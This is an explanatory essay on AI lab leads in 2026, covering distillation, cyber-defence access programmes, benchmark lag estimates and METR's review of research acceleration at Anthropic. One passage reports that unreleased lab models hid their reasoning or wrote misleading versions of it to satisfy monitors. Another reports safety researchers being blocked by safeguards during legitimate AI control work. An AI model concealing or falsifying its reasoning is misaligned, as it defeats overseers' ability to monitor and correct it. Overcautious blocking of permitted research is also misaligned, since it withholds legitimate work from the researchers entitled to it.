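With d at 0.5, the gap grows from 7 points to about 8.5, but the follower's lag shrinks from 3.3 months to 1.9 because each month now adds more points. Someone could therefore conclude from the gap in points that the leader is pulling away, or from the gap in months that the follower is catching up.

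The labs can partly control d. If releasing and publishing less cut d from 1 to 0.5, the gap in this example would start to grow even with no change in anyone's research.

### Whether secrecy can stop the spread

The main reply to the view that leads wear away is that a competitor can't send questions to a model that only a lab's own staff can use. This reply becomes stronger if labs keep more of their best models in-house, as Patel expects. Labs can also stop describing their methods and limit how many employees know the details. They can try to block distillation of their public models. By April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun to share information about distillation through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. The US security agencies also advised labs to subtly alter their models' answers to suspected copiers to make the data less useful. Michael Kratsios, the White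 House science adviser, argued that the abilities of distilled models might not hold up as these defences improved, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

Followers could still learn from other models. Lambert's *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* points out that the best open-weight models are now strong enough to be teachers, which reduces the need for Claude or GPT. Even a weak teacher can be useful. In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026), one small teacher made a student slightly worse at predicting the kind of text it had trained on, but slightly better at predicting other text and at practical tasks. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing access to American models would set Chinese labs back temporarily, and would hurt independent labs most because large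 technology companies have plenty of their own data. These alternatives would help followers keep improving, but wouldn't give them an ability that exists only in a leader's internal model.

Theft could also erase a lead, because someone who copies a model's parameter file gets everything the model can do, including the rare behaviour that distillation misses. In 2023, a hacker stole details of OpenAI's internal AI work, and Meta's LLaMA model leaked online, after which many developers built their own versions of it. In 2024, US prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. But Meta had already been giving LLaMA to selected researchers, and none of these cases gave a competitor a leading lab's best internal model. A thief would also need enough chips to run the model, and would have to steal again when the lab built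 a better one.

Developers who are behind may also work out the leader's methods for themselves. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning when it launched the model in September 2024. About four months later, DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well, and published an account of its training. US agencies accuse DeepSeek of using American models' outputs to train R1, so it may not be a case of independent rediscovery. In security, smaller models have reproduced some of Mythos Preview's results.

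Epoch AI is more doubtful that labs with little computing power can keep up through innovation. It notes that companies with a lot of computing power produced many of the most important advances, including the first reasoning models, and sees no reason to expect labs with less to innovate faster. A method is easier to rediscover once somebody has shown that it works, and the leading labs still hint at this when they announce what their unreleased models have done. But a rival has to find the method, which can take many failed experiments, so the companies most likely to succeed are those that are close behind and already have plenty of chips.

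## The view that lending access can replace ownership

Most organisations that could use a very strong AI model have no plans to build one. A hospital wants secure software and does not care who owns the model that found the flaws. On this view, a lab's lead matters much less if the lab lends its best model to the people who need it. Defenders can also do more with such a model than attackers can. In June 2026 the R Street Institute, a US think tank that favours free markets, gave the example of a bank and an attacker with the same AI system. The bank can run the system directly on its own source code and permanently fix a flaw that the attacker could only exploit.

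In practice, a lab lends a model by giving an approved organisation an account with fewer safeguards, usually for a fee.

### How Project Glasswing grew

Anthropic itself chose the first members of Project Glasswing. The eleven launch partners it named in April 2026 were mostly large US technology companies. Members could use Mythos Preview to search their own code and open-source code for flaws, and to stage attacks on their own systems. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave another $4 million to open-source security groups. It asked partners to share what they learned where they could, and promised a public report within 90 days. Once the credits ran out, partners would pay $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, approved organisations now pay about a third of those prices for the newest version, the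 same as the public pays for Fable 5.2.

On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Many worked in power, water, healthcare, communications or hardware, which the first group had barely covered. Others maintained software that governments and companies around the world rely on. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the company chose them because, for most, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before using the model. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also got access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). On 12 June, the US government's order interrupted everyone's access.

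Even 200 members were far too few, because Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced security tools. It couldn't vet them all closely, so in August it began letting companies on its Enterprise plan run Mythos 5 through a product called Claude Security, which provides the model's results without direct access to the model. A user selects code, and the model scans it and returns a list of flaws, each with a category, severity rating, confidence rating and suggested fix. A person has to approve every patch.

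Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the riskiest behaviour occurs when someone can steer a model directly. Users of the service never talk to the model, so they can't tell it to write an exploit. Anthropic has also started working with security companies to build Mythos 5 into their products in the same way. A list of unrepaired flaws would still be valuable to an attacker, so the service is only safe if customers scan code they own, as Anthropic intends.

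In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing with an older scheme for security professionals. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers:

- *Defense Access* covers work such as responding to break-ins, analysing malicious software and checking whether a flaw is real. Individuals can apply as well as organisations, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days.
- *Red Team Access* lets organisations write exploits and attack systems whose owners have agreed to it. Up to 75 people in each organisation can use it.
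- *Specialized Access* is for testing systems such as power grids, flight software and transfers between banks. It allows up to 25 people, and Anthropic reviews each application with the US government. Existing Glasswing members move into this tier.

Approval normally covers only an organisation's own systems. A security firm that wants to use the model for clients needs separate permission, and its clients may receive only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed. Anthropic doesn't yet allow firms to sell products that let customers prompt the model themselves. By default, it also keeps records of how approved users work with the model so it can look for misuse.

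### How OpenAI's programme differs

OpenAI started with identity checks instead of a list of invited partners. In April, while Anthropic was lending Mythos Preview to a few dozen organisations, OpenAI added levels to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. Users who passed stricter checks got more powerful tools, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

OpenAI also lent a different kind of model. Mythos Preview was more capable than anything Anthropic sold to the public. But GPT-5.5-Cyber, previewed in May, was trained mainly to refuse less than the public GPT-5.5, and OpenAI didn't expect it to be much better at security work. In an example from OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), the ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write an exploit for a publicly known flaw, but the version for verified defenders wrote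 one. When the next request was to run the exploit against a live server, the defenders' version refused and only GPT-5.5-Cyber went ahead.

By August, OpenAI was offering two levels of access through its Daybreak programme. Daybreak Blue removes the separate systems that block security requests to OpenAI's general models, while Daybreak Red provides models trained specifically for security. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each model carried out advanced requests, such as getting around a login. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the new Red model, did so 95% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model, did so 1.5% of the time with its usual safeguards and only 2% with Blue access, because the model itself still refused. Blue access therefore helps with reviewing code or investigating a break-in, but hardly helps with the most sensitive work. GPT-5.6-Cyber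 also had extra training in finding unknown flaws, though it did worse than Sol on one test because its reports were sometimes too short.

OpenAI's programme grew larger than Glasswing. By September it had approved 2,000 organisations and workspaces. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and technical help, which the company hoped defenders would use within six months. OpenAI gave priority to water and power companies, local governments, small banks and others with little money for security.

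The two programmes became more alike during the year. Both now have levels of access, and both let security companies build the models into their services. They still differ for independent researchers, who can apply for OpenAI's most permissive level, Daybreak Red, but only for Anthropic's lowest level.

### Why defenders might go first

In the Lawfare article *Beyond Glasswing*, security researchers Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) explain why it makes sense to start with the maintainers of widely shared software. They made a very similar proposal in May 2025, suggesting that AI developers form small coalitions with organisations such as Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation, all three of which later joined Glasswing.

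Their argument depends on software products sharing open-source components. A flaw in one component may expose thousands of products, but its maintainers can protect everyone who installs the update by fixing it once. If maintainers get a strong model before attackers do, they can fix many flaws while few people are able to find them. Ee and Kraprayoon call this period an *adaptation buffer*. They note that open-weight models have tended to trail the best models by about eight months, which is a rough guide to how long the buffer might last. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to 12 months.

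Anthropic hopes the benefit will outlast this period, and spoke of a "durable advantage" for defenders in April and a "permanent advantage" in June. Defenders could achieve this by clearing out old flaws and checking new code before anyone uses it, as many Glasswing partners had begun to do. Attackers who later got an equally strong model would then have fewer flaws to find. But "permanent" seems too strong, because programmers keep writing new code, not all of them will check it this way, and a better model may find flaws that Mythos missed.

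Ee and Kraprayoon also think much of the head start will be wasted if defenders get access but no other help. A patch can break the system it was meant to protect, so a hospital has to test it first, and may not have anyone to do so. They want governments to help decide which defenders come first, turn models into tools that suit a water plant or a hospital, and send engineers to install them. Limiting access also delays benefits in other fields and makes a lab's claims about its model harder to check.

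Anthropic has since moved in this direction. In October, it admitted that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough, even though partners had found many flaws (Anthropic, 2026). It announced it would provide on-site engineers for organisations that protect infrastructure, and free, regular scans for open-source projects.

### Why outsiders have worse access

People outside the labs need strong models for safety research and auditing as well as security. *Model access for third-parties*, a 2026 post, lists five reasons why independent safety researchers and auditors may have worse access than a lab's own staff. The table gives these reasons in the post's order, from most to least serious, and adds what lending could do about each.

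| Cause | What happens | What lending can do |
|---|---|---|
| Non-release | The lab never sells its best model, or offers it only to partners such as the military | Solves the problem for chosen borrowers, if the lab agrees to lend that model |
| Delay | The lab's staff use a model for months before anyone else | Shortens the wait if lending starts before public release |
| Safeguards | The public model refuses work that the lab's staff can do | Removes most refusals for approved work |
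| Cost and usage limits | Outsiders can't afford to run the model as much, or the lab doesn't let them | Free credits cover the cost, but a shortage of chips can still limit use |
| Extra training | Only the lab can train the model further for particular tasks | Helps only if borrowers may train the model too |

Glasswing initially dealt with the most serious cause, because partners could use a model that nobody else could buy. The current security programmes mainly remove safeguards. No programme helps with a model that a lab keeps entirely to itself.

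The post gives rough figures for Patel's point about release delays. It predicts that public models will trail internal ones by three to six months, and uses a forecast of AI progress to estimate how far behind this could leave outsiders. In the forecast, by February 2029 the best AI makes software research 84 times faster than it would be without AI. A three-month-old model makes it only nine times faster, and a six-month-old model 3.3 times faster. These numbers are speculative and, according to the post, too high for the kinds of work most outsiders do.

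The post presented safeguards as a smaller concern because its author had not seen safety researchers complain about them, but several then did in the comments. One said that cybersecurity safeguards had become a "huge issue" for work on AI control, which studies how to use AI safely even if it might try to cause harm. Another had been blocked fairly often while using Fable 5 just to review documents and think through strategy.

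Some of the blocked work was research on AI itself, which the security programmes don't necessarily help with. One commenter had never seen an equivalent programme that relaxed safeguards on AI research. The post also deliberately leaves out rival labs, so its case for wider access doesn't extend to the companies that most want to catch up.

### Objections to labs as gatekeepers

The R Street Institute objects that restricted access lets a lab or a government pick winners. Large companies can afford lawyers and lobbyists, and firms that depend on official favour may spend money on keeping it instead of improving their products. Some evidence supports this concern. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Anthropic also sells a security product, Claude Security, so it may be deciding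 whether a competitor can use its model.

R Street would let the market decide who gets the models, partly because it believes attackers already have good alternatives. It cites a test by the security startup Aisle in which all eight small models detected a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos. But Aisle gave the models the relevant code instead of making them search the whole operating system for it, so the test doesn't show that attackers would gain nothing from Mythos. In June, Anthropic said it knew of no developer with safeguards strong enough to release such a model's hacking abilities to everyone.

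Anthropic has partly answered the complaint about favouritism by publishing its criteria and accepting applications, but it still writes the criteria and judges who meets them. In April it suggested that an independent body might eventually be the best place for this kind of work, but Anthropic kept most decisions under the October programme.

Small firms and independent researchers had little chance of joining Glasswing at first. They can now apply for Defense Access, and open-source maintainers can get free scans. The higher tiers are harder to reach. A small testing firm without a recognised credential can get Red Team Access only if it has been registered for at least a year, employs two testers with suitable certificates and can document recent work. These checks exclude new startups, however good their staff, but they also make it harder for criminals to get access through a fake security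 company. For a small water utility, the bigger obstacle may be that nobody on staff has time to use the model. OpenAI is trying to address this by combining access with training and practical help in a pilot with MS-ISAC, a US body that helps state and local organisations with security.

Borrowers can also lose their access. Under the terms of its programme, Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time, at its sole discretion, if it sees activity that breaks its policies. The June order showed that a customer can also lose access without doing anything wrong. Patches that a bank has already installed keep working after its account closes, so even a short loan can have lasting benefits. But a bank that relies on the model daily to investigate alerts is in a much weaker position and would need a second supplier.

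Independent evaluators, who test models for dangerous abilities, depend on access even more. They often need a model before its release, and only the lab can provide it. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that some evaluators said they now got days instead of weeks. Researchers often had to share one connection with other testers, and quickly reached its usage limit. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at METR, said that because labs give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". This dependence is a serious weakness because evaluators may have to publish bad news about the lab.

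The labs sometimes provide what evaluators need. OpenAI gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to the US and UK governments' AI testing institutes, and METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual restrictions. But Apollo Research, another evaluator, could use Fable 5 only with strict limits on AI research, according to a comment on *Model access for third-parties*.

Finally, borrowers may be a model behind the owner. OpenAI gave defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber in August, days after it delayed the stronger Astra because of its hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). When Astra was ready, OpenAI gave its advanced security functions first to a small group of testers, with Daybreak Blue users to follow, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). One version can make a considerable difference. On one of Anthropic's security tests, Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7%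 and Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3%.

This delay may not matter much for a hospital or a bank. It needs a better model than its attackers have, and most attackers are further behind than the borrowers. A rival AI company competes with the lab itself, so an older model leaves it at a disadvantage even if it can use that model without restrictions.

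## How far ahead the leading labs are

Anyone can test the models that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell, so outsiders know roughly how far other developers' models trail them. Outsiders know much less about how far those public models trail the ones the labs use internally. A university that runs an open-weight model is behind the labs' own researchers by both gaps combined.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

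Researchers usually compare models on *benchmarks*, fixed sets of tasks with agreed ways of marking the answers. A benchmark stops being useful once the best models get nearly everything right, and nobody runs every model on every test. The research group Epoch AI therefore combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI).

The idea comes from exams. Suppose some students sit an easy paper, others sit a hard one, and a few sit both. The results of those few show how much harder the second paper was, so an examiner can place everyone on one scale. In the simplest version, a model with capability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

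p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

If a model's capability θ equals a task's difficulty δ, the model has an even chance of solving the task. A computer then finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the known results. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) used this formula to test DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model released in April 2026. On CAISI's scale, every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task where DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance.

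Epoch does something similar with whole benchmarks instead of single questions, and sets its scale so that GPT-5 scores 150.

| Model | Developer | Date | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 126 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 150 |
| Muse Spark | Meta | April 2026 | 155 |
| Kimi K2.6 (open-weight) | Moonshot AI | April 2026 | 152 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | April 2026 | 159 |
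| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | September 2026 | 166 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | by October 2026 | 166 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | September 2026 | 169 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | November 2026 | 174 |

The scores up to April come from Epoch AI (2026). In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared the top score of 166. Epoch's newsletter of 11 November gave the scores of GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2. Within a week, GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly matched Fable 5.2.

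Small differences in score mean little because the margins of error are wide. Epoch's range for GPT-5.5 Pro, for example, was 156 to 167. Models with the same score can also differ a lot in practice. When Epoch's staff graded both November models on tasks from their own jobs, Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% (Epoch AI, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

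The leading labs are close together, but the gap between them is sometimes as large as the gap between them and their pursuers. In October, Gemini 4 Argon was three points below the top model. Fable 5.2 then widened that gap to eight points, which is how far the best open-weight models had trailed the top on average that spring. Meta, which has far more money than most open-weight developers, did better than they did in April, when its Muse Spark scored about as well as models that Anthropic and OpenAI had released two months earlier.

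### How far behind open-weight models are

Epoch AI used model scores to estimate how many months the best open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and looked for the latest date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. The lag averaged four months, and the difference in score averaged eight points.

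"Not clearly better" is a generous test. Epoch recalculated the index many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model to have the higher score on the index itself, the lag grew to six months. Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 and came out on 20 April 2026, five months after Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5. Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind on release by the stricter test, but it may have counted as level with Gemini 3 Pro by the generous one, since the margins of error overlap.

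The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka made the most recent estimate in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), using a different scale, the Progress Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December, Fable 5.2 led with 368. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best open-weight model from the United States, scored 323, which put it 177 days behind.

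Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its parameters on 4 November. The lag then grew by a day every day because nobody released a better open-weight model. This is one reason an average over many days, like Epoch's, tends to be longer than the lag on release day. Moonshot itself was less than 64 days behind, because it had released the model in October, before it published the parameters.

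Government testers have generally found longer lags. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the best US models. The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) looked at hacking ability alone and put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones in July. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a similar lag for Z.ai's GLM-5.3, using a version of Epoch's index that covers only security.

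Kimi K3.1 Pro then did better, matching Anthropic's June model on three new simulated networks, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December. The lag was about five months, counting to the day anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro. AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held" since July.

### Why the estimates differ

DeepSeek's own results suggested that V4 Pro was about two months behind, while CAISI's suggested eight. Both results may be accurate, because they come from different tests. DeepSeek chose which benchmarks to report. CAISI chose its nine benchmarks before seeing any results, and included two whose questions aren't public.

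| Test | Task | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 (public) | Competition mathematics | 99% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond (public) | Science questions | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (public) | Repairing software | 81% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 46% |
| PortBench (private) | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 44% |

A developer can tune a model to public benchmarks by training it on similar problems, or even on the test questions. *How far behind are open models?* looked for this effect in 17 benchmarks. Open-weight models were roughly four to six months behind on the nine public ones and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones. Epoch acknowledges that its own estimate may be too short for the same reason.

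Tuning probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Both models score close to full marks on the mathematics problems, so those problems can't show much of a gap between them. DeepSeek's model also did far worse on CAISI's hacking challenges, which came from a public website. The harder tests require a model to work through many steps, and open-weight models may be weaker at that.

AISI's July results fit this explanation. On short tasks that tested one skill at a time, GLM-5.2 did about as well as models released four months earlier. On a 32-step simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI treats the longer lag as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind.

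Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used another measure of long tasks, based on data from METR. It is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. On this measure, open-weight models were about 4.4 months behind closed ones. The task length for closed models doubled every 5.5 months, so this lag meant they could do tasks about 1.74 times as long as open-weight models could. But the task length for open-weight models doubled every 3.9 months. If both rates continued, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months. Mozilla campaigns for open software and has an interest in this result, though its estimate of the present lag is close to Epoch's.

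The comparison also changes when price is included. AISI compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair always solved. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28 and was about as good at the short tasks. One attempt by Opus 4.5 therefore cost as much as about 45 by DeepSeek V4 Pro. The price advantage over stronger models was smaller, with GLM-5.2 costing $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 costing $15.17.

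AISI gave all its models the same token limits, as most testers do. Giving them the same spending limit instead would shorten the lag wherever a user can try many times and easily recognise a success, such as when a program passes its checks. It wouldn't shorten the lag on tasks that the cheaper model never solves. CAISI also found smaller savings than AISI when it compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with a cheap US model, GPT-5.4 mini. DeepSeek's model cost from 53% less to 41% more, depending on the benchmark.

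### Why months and points can disagree

A follower's gap in ECI points is the leaders' yearly gain multiplied by the follower's lag in years. According to Epoch, the best ECI score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, a developer three months behind trails by about 3.5 points. If the pace doubles to 28 points a year, the same lag leaves it 7 points behind.

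The lag in months can therefore shrink while the gap in points grows, as happened in the gap model. If a follower cuts its lag from four months to three while the pace of progress doubles, it goes from 4.7 points behind to 7.

The lead in months is more useful to a hospital that needs to know how long it has to repair its software before attackers have a tool like Mythos. A company that sells a coding assistant needs to know how much better its competitor's product is today, and the lead in points comes closer to measuring that.

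In November 2026, five days after Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's parameters, Anthropic released Fable 5.2, which raised the highest score. This put Kimi, an open-weight model, further behind in points. Its lag in days didn't increase, because that lag is counted from the day in September when Fable 5.1 passed Kimi's level.

Epoch's figures of eight points and four months imply a pace of 24 points a year, much faster than the trend. Under the strict rule the lag is six months, which implies 16 points a year, much closer to the trend. The four-month figure is shorter mainly because the generous rule decides doubtful cases in favor of open-weight models.

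The pace may have doubled since then. The best score rose at about 13 points a year from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, then at about 27 points a year from April to Fable 5.2 in November. These rates are rough because Epoch re-estimates old scores as new results come in, and because one very good model at the end of the period makes a large difference. But they are consistent with METR's finding that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast as before.

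### Whether open-weight models are catching up

How much the gap has narrowed depends heavily on where the comparison starts. *How far behind is open-source AI?* finds that the lag on another Artificial Analysis index fell from 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 to 3.4 months for GLM-5.2 in mid-2026. But DeepSeek released R1 only a month after V3, and the gap on the 17 benchmarks mentioned above was smallest around then. A comparison on those benchmarks that starts in January 2025 therefore shows no improvement by open-weight developers.

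Raschka's release-day figures have no clear trend either. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, R1 was 130 days behind in 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro had the smallest recent gap, at 64 days, but Ergo, released four weeks later, was 175 days behind.

Comparing models over several years is also difficult, because any single set of tests would be too hard for those from 2023 or too easy for those from 2026. So SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, divides the history into eras and compares models on the tests that mattered at the time.

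Estimates from the same organisation are easier to compare. Epoch AI found an average lag of three months and seven points between January 2023 and October 2025, and of four months and eight points in early 2026. That is a slight widening, but the 90% range for the newer gap was 7–11 points, so the change could be due to chance. AISI found that the lag in hacking fell from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months in July 2026, and then stayed about the same. The gap in general ability also narrowed over two years, to 4–8 months, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which used outside data.

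The gap in months has been fairly steady during 2026, but the gap in ECI points is harder to judge. Mozilla counted a gap of only five points on 1 September, but Fable 5.1 came out that same day, according to Raschka's dates, and the best score has since risen further. If the lag in months has stayed the same while the pace of progress has doubled, the gap in points has also doubled. That is quite possible, but Epoch's published averages stop in May, before most of the increase in pace.

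### The gap inside the labs

These comparisons exclude models that labs have not released. Raschka and Epoch both warn that a lab may have reached a score privately before its public model did.

The Axios report of 24 November by Mills is still the most detailed account of the unreleased models. Its two dozen or more sources said the models were far more powerful than the public ones, and that rapid advances in mathematics, science, security and AI research had made them difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Some models hid their reasoning, or wrote a misleading version of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. According to Mills, though, none yet surpassed people in virtually every field.

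An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company was responsible for how it used models internally as well as for what it released, and might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us". As an example, the spokesperson said Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve its security.

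When a lab delays only a model's release, the gap between its own staff and the public grows. Delaying training doesn't widen that gap, because the staff have to wait too.

Two dozen sources is a lot for a story like this, and the companies' mathematical proofs support their account. But the sources are anonymous, and an employee might reasonably call a model "far more powerful" if it led by eight points, the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or by much more.

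Dates are more precise, but they give only the minimum time that a lab had a model before the public did. The table compares the date of the first public evidence that each model existed with the date the public could first use it.

| Model | Known to exist by | Public release | Minimum delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 30 November 2022 | 14 March 2023 | 15 weeks |
| OpenAI's o3 | 20 December 2024 | 16 April 2025 | 17 weeks |
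| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | 9 June 2026, as Fable 5 with safeguards | 9 weeks |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 26 October 2026 | 17 November 2026 | 3 weeks |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | 6 October 2026 | None by 24 November 2026 | 7 weeks so far |

The third row compares two different models of the same class, because Anthropic never released Mythos Preview to everyone.

The first date in each row is the earliest day outsiders could tell that the model existed, so the shorter delays in 2026 may not mean that labs now release models sooner. OpenAI announced o3 long before it was ready to sell it, whereas the earliest evidence of GPT-6.2 Astra is the day an outside tester got access. If OpenAI's staff had already used Astra for three months by then, the true delay was as long as o3's.

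The table also leaves out models that no outsider has heard of. Some are never released, so a list of released models can't include the longest delays. In August 2025, for example, outsiders knew about the unreleased model that Acharya and Delaney discussed in *The Hidden AI Frontier* only because OpenAI had announced its gold-medal results in mathematics.

Anthropic now releases public models in quick succession. Fable 5.1 came 12 weeks after Fable 5, and Fable 5.2 came 10 weeks after that. Frequent releases keep the best public model from getting very old, but they don't put a firm limit on the gap between public and internal models, because a lab can have more than one unreleased generation at a time.

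Brinton's estimate that Anthropic's internal models were about five points ahead of the public models on average is the closest thing to a measurement of the lead. If those points are comparable with Epoch's, the lead was a little over four months if models improved by 14 points a year, or about two months if they improved by 27. By that estimate, someone who downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro in early December had a model three months behind the public ones and five to seven months behind those available to Anthropic's own staff.

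Patel expects this internal lead to grow in both months and points. The dates neither confirm nor contradict the forecast about months. The forecast about points needs less evidence, because faster progress alone would make it come true. To check either forecast, outsiders would need to know when a lab's staff began using each model and how it scored on that day.

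## Whether the best model speeds up its owner's research

An internal lead of a few points matters much more if the lab can use it to build its next model sooner. Until the autumn of 2026, outsiders had little evidence that this was happening beyond the labs' own claims. Anthropic then let the evaluation group METR examine its internal records.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and together put in the hours of two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training, staff numbers and AI use, including scores for unreleased Anthropic models. METR took no payment but accepted free tokens, which it mostly used to analyse the data.

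In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A well-specified task, such as making a program run faster without changing its output, has a clear goal and a clear way to check the result. METR is unsure how far the finding applies to messier work.

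The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

That interval applies to one way of analysing the scores. When METR tried others, its estimates ranged from 1.1, which would be hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or to 3.

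Much of the evidence that AI progress is accelerating comes from unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) observes that one could argue from the public models alone that progress jumped once, with Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at its old rate, but that this argument fails once internal models are included.

The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR counts models from all developers. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case its own scores would be the better guide.

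Readers can't check most of this because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks, and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that could help competitors move faster. If that is right, rivals could speed up by learning how Anthropic works, without getting its model.

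METR could say it disagreed with a redaction, but it acknowledged that it might lose access in future if it criticised companies. Partway through the project, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety work and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on that question.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

*Research acceleration* is how many times faster AI research advances with AI's help. It is smaller than METR's headline figure, which also includes speedups from other causes. METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but called this substantially uncertain. If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, the company would be going about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help.

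METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. It thinks factors other than AI probably helped start the change in late 2025. AI still can't make very significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, though researchers told METR they saw "signs of life".

A doubling of pace doesn't prove that AI is doing the research. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, around the time labs turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. AI did little of the labs' research then, so one good idea from people can apparently produce a speed-up of this size. METR must have had other grounds for crediting AI in 2026, but Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic redacted them. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but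 didn't take part in the assessment or see the full version.

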